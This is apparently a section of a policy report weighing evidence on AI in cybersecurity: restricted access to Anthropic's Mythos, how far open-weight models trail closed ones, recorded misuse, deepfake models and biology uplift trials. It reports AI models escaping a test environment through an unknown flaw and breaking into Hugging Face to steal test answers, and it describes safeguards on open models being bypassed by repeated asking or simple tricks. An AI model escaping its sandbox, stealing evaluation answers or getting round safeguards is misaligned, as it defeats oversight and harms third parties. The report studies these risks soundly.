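### What Anthropic released, and to whom

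By early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in software and write working exploits with little human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

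Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to search their own software and open-source software. Some of them had already had it for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

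IBM joined in May. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it gave defenders access first to help get important software repaired before then.

Anthropic later widened access in more limited forms. From August, business customers could have a successor, Mythos 5, scan their code, but they received only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted security teams, described in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In a test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards at the most restricted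 level blocked 46. At the next level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Defenders who want to test their systems by attacking them therefore need nearly all the capabilities an attacker would want.

### Choosing firms to compare

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 firms (the eleven partners, IBM and Anthropic). The study counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month, then used difference-in-differences to compare these firms with others that didn't have the model. The result depends on which firms are used as the comparison.

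| Comparison group | Advantage | Weakness | Estimated rise in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | Anthropic bars them from all its models | Much smaller, with different disclosure rules | About 120% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms from that group | Closer in size | Still publish 5 flaws a month each, against the partners' 29 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Attacks on them come to light as quickly as attacks on partners | Some may have had the model | About 40% |

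Mosk relied mainly on the Chinese firms because none of them could join at any stage. Many make similar products, such as phones and routers. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. These rules would have distorted the comparison if they had been tightened in spring 2026, but not if they stayed the same. Mosk found no sign of tightening. Chinese vendors published more flaws after the launch, and outside researchers, who can publish without a vendor's cooperation, accounted for about the same share as before. Nobody can check whether the authorities held back flaws that never reached a public database.

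Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, made no difference because they had published only ten flaws in the period.

The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Intel and Adobe, resemble the partners more closely. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some may have joined in the June expansion. But some could have had the model earlier, as part of the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Cloudflare is one of the 26, and Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs as part of the project. Cloudflare publishes too few flaws to change the estimate much, but a larger firm with early access would have made the project's effect look smaller than it was.

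The average partner published 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 in the six months after it, a much larger rise than the estimated 120%. Microsoft and Google account for most of that rise, whereas the 120% estimate gives every firm equal weight. With a second model, which counts flaws directly and so gives large firms more weight, the estimate is a tripling. The same choice of weights divided researchers on gun-carrying laws, but here both methods show an increase.

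Other checks support the result. Testing an imaginary launch date one year earlier showed no effect, and leaving out any single partner still gave a rise of at least 99%. Disclosures began to climb in March, when partners already had the model. The extra flaws do not seem to be old ones that firms had held back, because the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The rise was largest among flaws that could do the most damage, which went up about two and a half times.

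### How much of the rise came from Mythos

The Chinese firms had none of Anthropic's models, so the gap between them and the partners could partly reflect Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026, rather than Mythos. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the rise linked to Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. The split is rough because the February estimate also includes March, when the partners were already trying Mythos.

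Who found the vulnerabilities raises a similar doubt. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published finds a month per firm to 32. This increase is the most direct evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Individual researchers with no listed employer, who could not use Mythos, tripled their reports on the partners' products, from about 11 a month per firm to 33. Most of the increase in outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. If many of these newcomers were using public AI tools and preferred famous American products to Chinese routers, some of the rise would have happened without Project Glasswing.

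The project also gave partners free use of the model, shared methods and a good reason for executives to pay attention to security. Mosk's estimate covers the model and these other benefits together.

### Fewer attacks, or a longer list

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4%. The chance that a published flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were already using it, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms.

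The number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. After it, the firms published at least two-thirds more, about 570 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5 (1.1%). The share fell by 40% only because the firms published more flaws, as in the earlier example of the software maker. Mosk accepts this and writes that the lower share "reflects dilution".

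The fall in the share of zero-days has the same weakness. Many zero-days come to light because somebody notices an attack, but flaws that an AI model finds by reading code, almost by definition, do not. Adding hundreds of such flaws to the list lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers have as many as before.

If the project had got ahead of attackers, the number of zero-days should have fallen as well as their share. The number may still fall later, because attackers using a secret flaw in the summer of 2026 had probably found it before April. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

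The unchanged count is good news in one respect, because doubling the number of published flaws could have brought many more break-ins. Earlier studies had found that disclosure can bring attacks forward. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws did increase by about two-thirds, roughly in step with disclosures, and a standard scoring system rated the added flaws as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Attackers seem not to have used the extra opportunities, perhaps because they can work on only so many flaws at once.

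The evidence for "no change" is thin. It comes from comparing the partners with the 26 non-Chinese firms, and it covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch. For exploitation within three months, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. This is true for exploitation within three months, but the margin of error for exploitation within one month extends to 2.6 times the earlier number. The fall in the share is also uncertain. Compared with the Chinese firms, it was significant over one month but not over three, and compared with the non-Chinese firms, it was significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

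Delays in detecting attacks make the Chinese comparison more uncertain. When attackers used a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence typically appeared 175 days after the flaw was published, compared with the same day for the partners' products. Most attacks on Chinese firms therefore don't show up in public evidence within any short period. Only eight of their flaws counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 of the partners'.

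### Where the outside researchers went

Large software firms pay outside researchers who report flaws, a practice called a bug bounty. These researchers did not get Mythos, and they now had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had been credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers were just as likely as before to be active in a given month.

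Some of the benefit therefore reached firms that did not have the model, much as hidden car trackers protected owners who had not bought one. The drop per person is small, about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on the partners' code. Some of it may have begun before the launch, because these researchers' reports on the partners' code had been falling gradually through 2025.

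If researchers moved to Mosk's comparison firms, those firms would have published more flaws because of the project, and the estimated effect on the partners would be too low. Early access among the non-Chinese firms would also lower the estimate, while the newcomers with public AI tools would raise it.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Mosk found that the partners did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported through one large bounty programme, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on repairs as fast as before. But both measures cover only flaws that somebody had repaired or published, so they miss any still waiting in a queue.

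The queue is visible for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May 2026, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic had run Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
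| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The last two rows do not follow strictly from those above, because some maintainers asked to see findings before anyone had checked them. Maintainers had repaired 14% of the reported flaws.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of repairs. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some repairs are made without an announcement and so aren't counted. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

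In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Mosk cites tests by the American and British governments in which Mythos clearly beat the public models of the time, but these mainly measured attacking, including writing exploits. Anthropic itself said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. Schneier may therefore be partly right about finding flaws, while Mythos's bigger lead was in exploiting them, the ability that would matter most to an attacker.

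Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked the project since April. In September, Garrity (2026) compared the model's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202.

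By November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs in two months, while duplicates of other people's findings rose from 2 to more than 1,600. The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data over the internet, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all as low severity.

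The ratio of 217 to 37,966, about 0.6%, makes the results look worse than the evidence supports. The larger number includes findings that nobody has checked or reported to a maintainer, and the smaller one is probably too low, since VulnCheck counted 442 catalogue entries for flaws that Anthropic had found. A fairer measure is repairs as a share of flaws reported. In September the ledger showed about 2,300 reported flaws, of which maintainers had repaired 9%, or about 18% if the dashboard's figure of 421 repairs was right. Either rate is still poor. By then the 90-day period had run out for flaws reported before the May update, so waiting for deadlines no longer explains much of the delay. A shortage of maintainers' time is more likely the reason.

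VulnCheck also reported that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. Mosk treats a similar fact as consistent with the idea that defenders reached the flaws before attackers did. Both readings fit, because nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found on their own. The number is also not clearly low. About 1% of all published flaws are exploited within two or three months, so 442 ordinary flaws would produce four or five cases on average, and two or fewer by chance almost a fifth of the time.

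One of the two flaws was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reported that intruders were already using the flaw to get past the login and run their own programs on the machine. Users who have not updated the program may be worse off because of the discovery.

Organizations fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic reported that businesses using one of its public models on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. This matches older evidence that flaws were fixed faster at Google and Microsoft than in industrial equipment.

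In October Anthropic said that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that the true number was probably at least five times higher. This claim rests on a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms. Many of the other flaws are probably in companies' internal systems, where flaws rarely get a public entry, and some may still be waiting for repair.

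### Whether the repairs hold

Finding a flaw protects nobody if the repair is faulty. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared how well AI systems repair flaws with how well they exploit them. Because a model may have seen the solution to a public flaw in training or may look it up, the researchers built five test environments around flaws with no published solution, including real ones they had reported privately and vendors had not yet fixed.

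Seven AI systems worked alone on each environment, sometimes as attacker and sometimes as defender. The attacker had to produce a working exploit, and the defender had to write a repair that stopped the attack without breaking the program. Fixed tests, rather than another AI model, scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
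| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The two scores are not directly comparable, because half a point for a repair rewards something different from half a point for an exploit. Scores of zero are easier to interpret, and in two environments no system earned any credit for a repair, although several could at least partly exploit the same flaw.

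The balance between attack and repair also varied between systems. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that its maker promoted as an "open shield", had the best average repair score of the seven, at 0.32, but its attack score was 0.59. On a separate set of 209 public flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The older model looked more defensive mainly because it was worse at attacking. Repair beat attack in both environments built around cryptography.

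Heldt and colleagues then checked whether blocking the first exploit had fixed the flaw. In 92 of 524 tests, or 18%, at least one other exploit still worked. Some tests ran on partly repaired software, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. The AI systems also tended to overrate their own repairs. Of the 12 repairs to unpublished flaws that a system reported as complete and whose scores were known, 9 did not earn full marks.

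In a further experiment, an attacking system could read the defender's patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but that count includes any rounds in which the defender's patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to say what had happened. They chose software they had expertise in, so the results cover only a few hard cases. The human engineers who would normally check a patch were not involved.

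Faulty repairs undermine the most hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the attacker has no flaws left to exploit once the defender has found them all. In the earlier example of a program with 10 flaws, if one repair in six leaves another way in and the attacker finds it, the attacker still has about 1.7 usable flaws on average after the defender has found all 10. Better tools for everyone would then bring the attacker's chances to zero only if repairs also improved.

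### Why the study cannot settle the case for open release

Mosk's evidence supports a narrow claim about restricted access. Large firms with strong security teams can use a head start to find and publish many more flaws, and in the first months this did not visibly increase attacks on them. The evidence does not yet show that attacks fell, and Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the repairs.

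The project did not test giving everyone such a model, as supporters of open AI advocate. Mosk compared defenders who had Mythos with defenders who did not, and attackers had no access in either case. An open release would give the model to both sides on the same day, so its effect would depend on how quickly attackers could use it against unpatched software, which the project did not measure.

Difference-in-differences would struggle to measure the effect of an open release, even if one had happened, because the method needs some firms to go without access. If publishing Mythos had halved or doubled break-ins at every firm in the world, the percentage change would be the same in any two groups of firms, and the study would find no effect.

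The partners are also a poor guide to who would gain from an open release, because they write their own software, employ many engineers and can push updates to millions of devices. Such a release would also reach water companies and hospitals that depend on others to write and fix their software, and volunteer maintainers. The open-source figures suggest that many of these maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

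The case against restriction is also untested. Anthropic, a private company, decided which firms would get the model, and Mosk points out that the policy worked like an export control. Customers of the excluded firms had no say. Open release might have led many small vendors to fix flaws that the project never reached, but the study did not measure that benefit or any extra attacks that open release might have caused.

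Researchers can learn more when the head start ends. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months, so attackers should eventually have tools as good as Mythos Preview. Researchers can extend Mosk's measures as new records arrive. If exploited flaws then increase less at firms that had Mythos early than at similar firms that did not, the head start will have prevented attacks and not just added to the list of known flaws. An equal increase in both groups would suggest that the partners had mostly fixed flaws that attackers were never going to use.

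## Measuring open-weight AI: how fast it spreads and what misuse is recorded

A head start like Project Glasswing's lasts until attackers can download an equally capable model. Government testers and independent researchers have measured how long that takes, but the records of what people do with downloaded models are much poorer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave open and closed models the same hacking tests and looked for the closed model each open one matched. It concluded that the leading open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

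One part of the test was 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to a security expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

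The other part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking in its time. V4-Pro therefore trailed the leading closed models by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

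AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, which also lack the alarms and human defenders of a real company. The testers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. The testers also warned that the gap might not stay this narrow, since no open model they tested had yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

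The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

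Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran before the weights came out. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

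The testers also asked the models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is an exploit that runs the attacker's own code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The test was preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from this one set of tasks.

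K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which its average score doesn't show. The two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries 22 separate networks has a 90% chance of breaking into at least one. That rate is very uncertain after only ten attempts, and in a real company the failed attempts might set off alarms.

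In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap between open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several hacking tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores came from only a few tests.

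The October figure does not mean that the gap widened since July, because the two groups used different end dates. AISI counted the months between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matched it. Epoch counted back from the day of its analysis, so its gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights about two weeks later, roughly five months after closed models reached that level. AISI's method is more useful for defenders who want to know how long a head start lasts.

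The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability, and with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking.

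| Estimate | Open model | Tested on | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7, counted to October |
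| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 |

The gap looked smaller in Z.ai's own figures. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers choose which results to advertise, so an index of many tests run by outsiders is a better guide.

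### What safeguards remain

Developers can train open models to refuse harmful requests, but in these tests refusals rarely stopped the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. Simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same tricks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so its choice of tricks deserves some suspicion, but government testers also found that safeguards on Chinese open models barely slowed them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3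 can also benefit defenders.

Z.ai tried a small defender-first release, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In 2019 data from Kenna and Cyentia, owners took a month to patch half of their machines, so two weeks would be too short for most repairs to reach users, even if the partners had found every flaw on the first day.

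Moonshot tried something harder to undo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the model anyone can now download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A skilled team could also try to restore the missing knowledge with further training of the kind OpenAI gave its test copy of gpt-oss.

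Open models can already shorten the time users have to install a security fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it. Nobody was harmed in the experiment, and a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But it shows that an attacker no longer needs to be a browser expert or have an account with an AI company.

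### Who sees the misuse

Most of what the public knows about the criminal use of AI comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of malicious use covers 832 accounts it had banned. Google's threat intelligence group found in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly to do familiar work faster, and had not gained new kinds of attack from it.

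Cases involving open models are scarcer, and investigators find them in a different way.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: a criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms | Claude, run by Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring |
| 2025: a Chinese state-backed group spied on about 30 targets | Claude, run by Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring |
| 2025: a Russian military group's malware asked a model to write its commands | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, through an online service | Investigators in Ukraine found the malware |
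| July 2026: intruders broke into Hugging Face | Closed OpenAI models under test | Hugging Face's alarms, and OpenAI's own staff |
| August 2026: an automated attack hit Taiwan's government | "Open-source AI agents" | Researchers at the company Dream |

The Taiwan case, which Axios reported, is weaker evidence about open-weight models than it sounds, because an open-source agent (a program that directs a model) can direct a closed model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes what is apparently the same campaign and attributes it to suspected Chinese government hackers. An intelligence service as large as China's could probably have obtained a capable model without any public release.

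In the Russian case the model was open, but the malware reached it through an internet service, so each infected computer sent requests that somebody could trace. If the group had run the same model on its own server, investigators would have seen only that the infected machines were receiving commands. They can miss the AI entirely in such attacks.

The main bias in the record of misuse is that only hosted models leave logs a company can read. The 832 accounts are the ones Anthropic caught, so they do not show what share of criminals use Claude or whether criminals prefer closed models. If 400 of those users switched to a downloaded model after being banned, Anthropic's next count could fall by 400 while the number of criminals using AI stayed the same. Better enforcement by hosted services would then reduce recorded misuse by moving it to where companies can't see it.

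One study, *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS and Censys, 2026), gives a partial view of private use. Over 293 days, the two security research teams found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries whose owners had left Ollama, a popular program for running open models, exposed to the internet. They could read the operators' standing instructions to the model in about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity, Reuters reported. The sample misses careful criminals, who matter most, because they would not leave a server open to strangers. It also counts instructions, which may never have led to an attack.

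The security researcher Joshua Saxe expects private use to matter more as open models improve. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds criminals back, so the gain would come from an assistant that helps with every task and that no company can monitor or switch off. That gain would be hard to see in a count of zero-days. Sanabria (2026) wrote in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that attackers use AI to write fraudulent emails and copy websites, but that he had seen no increase in zero-day use. He thinks this is because old, unpatched flaws are still enough for most criminals.

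Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that little had changed in the first month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Anthropic had warned that month that the fallout from such capabilities spreading could be severe. After Lambert made his argument, a run of critical flaws in widely used software became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view, but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the turbulence.

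Neither month is strong evidence of whether the release did harm. In the Kenna and Cyentia data, attackers took two and a half months to reach half of the organisations they would eventually hit, so a quiet first month was likely even if the release did a lot of harm. The October flaws became public because somebody, possibly a defender, reported them. To link the flaws to GLM-5.3, researchers would need to know who found each one, what tools they used, and whether break-ins rose afterwards.

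### When hosted models refused a defender

The strongest recorded case for defenders is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An alarm system that uses AI to sort warnings detected the break-in.

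The staff first sent the log of more than 17,000 events to leading models run by other companies, but those models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours, where such work would usually take days. Using their own servers also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials or the attacker's data to another company for this analysis.

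They did not yet know which model had attacked them. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with refusals reduced and without its usual filters. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. No person intended harm, so the attack was an accident rather than misuse, although it shows what a capable attacker could do.

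Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that uneven access to models hurts the people trying to secure software. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes the worry that American restrictions will drive customers to Chinese models. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

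One case is enough to show that hosted safeguards can block a legitimate defender during a real attack. In this one, an open model several months behind the best closed ones was good enough for the defender's work. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a network, so defenders may often manage with an older model, while attackers gain more from the newest one.

The Hugging Face case cannot show how often this happens, or whether open weights were the only remedy. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fewer refusals. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, a hosted model might have done the same work, but the credentials would have left Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face also employs AI engineers and owns suitable computers, which most hospitals do not.

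Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to publish the case, while attackers who get good results from GLM-5.2 will not publish theirs. Companies that offer hosted models could provide a fairer count by checking how many of the requests they block come from customers later found to be investigating an attack.

### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence of harm from open models is much more direct for fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable in 2024, and Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt measured its scale in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They searched model descriptions on two sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models that users had adapted to depict a particular person.

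"Deepfakes on Demand" found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Download counts measure access and don't show how many victims there were. Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average, but someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of images with it. Some models may only ever produce innocent pictures, though many model descriptions signalled sexual use. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

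Such models later proved hard to withdraw. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. In July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. Sharing sites can still make the models harder to find, which probably stops some casual users.

Closed models can cause the same harm if the company allows it. From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) estimated that Grok, the model built into the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear. X restricted the feature after a public outcry. The company could switch off the tool for everyone at once, which nobody can do for the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The researchers could count Grok's images only because it posted them in public.

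Defenders gain almost nothing from having the same image model, because a woman whose classmate makes a fake picture of her cannot protect herself by making pictures of her own. Neither deterrence nor repair works here, so the remedies are removal, prosecution and restrictions on the tools.

### Novices in biology laboratories

Biological attacks cannot be counted this way, so researchers have run experiments to test whether AI makes beginners more capable. If a trial has a comparison group that can still use the internet, it directly measures what AI adds beyond internet access.

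*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory trial to have reported results so far. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the leading AI models of the time and the internet, or the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the skills needed to build a virus. The graders did not know who had used AI.

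About four people with AI (5.2%) and about five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance. Across all tasks combined, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. A tenfold improvement is therefore very unlikely, but AI could have slightly reduced success or doubled it. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

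Written and computer-based tests show much larger effects. In a small controlled trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Almost 90% of those with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

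The most likely reason for the difference is that laboratory work takes more than a good written answer. Someone who knows what to do can still contaminate a sample or misread a result, and eight weeks may be too short to learn to avoid such mistakes. If so, a written test overstates how much AI helps a beginner, while a short laboratory trial may miss how much it helps someone with more time.

The trials also studied beginners. A student with two years in a laboratory is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" and might gain more from the same model. The trials used older models, too. Open models trailed closed ones by only a few months in general ability, so anyone can now download a model at least as capable overall as those in the 2025 laboratory trial.

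## Carrying the evidence over to a decision on releasing an AI model

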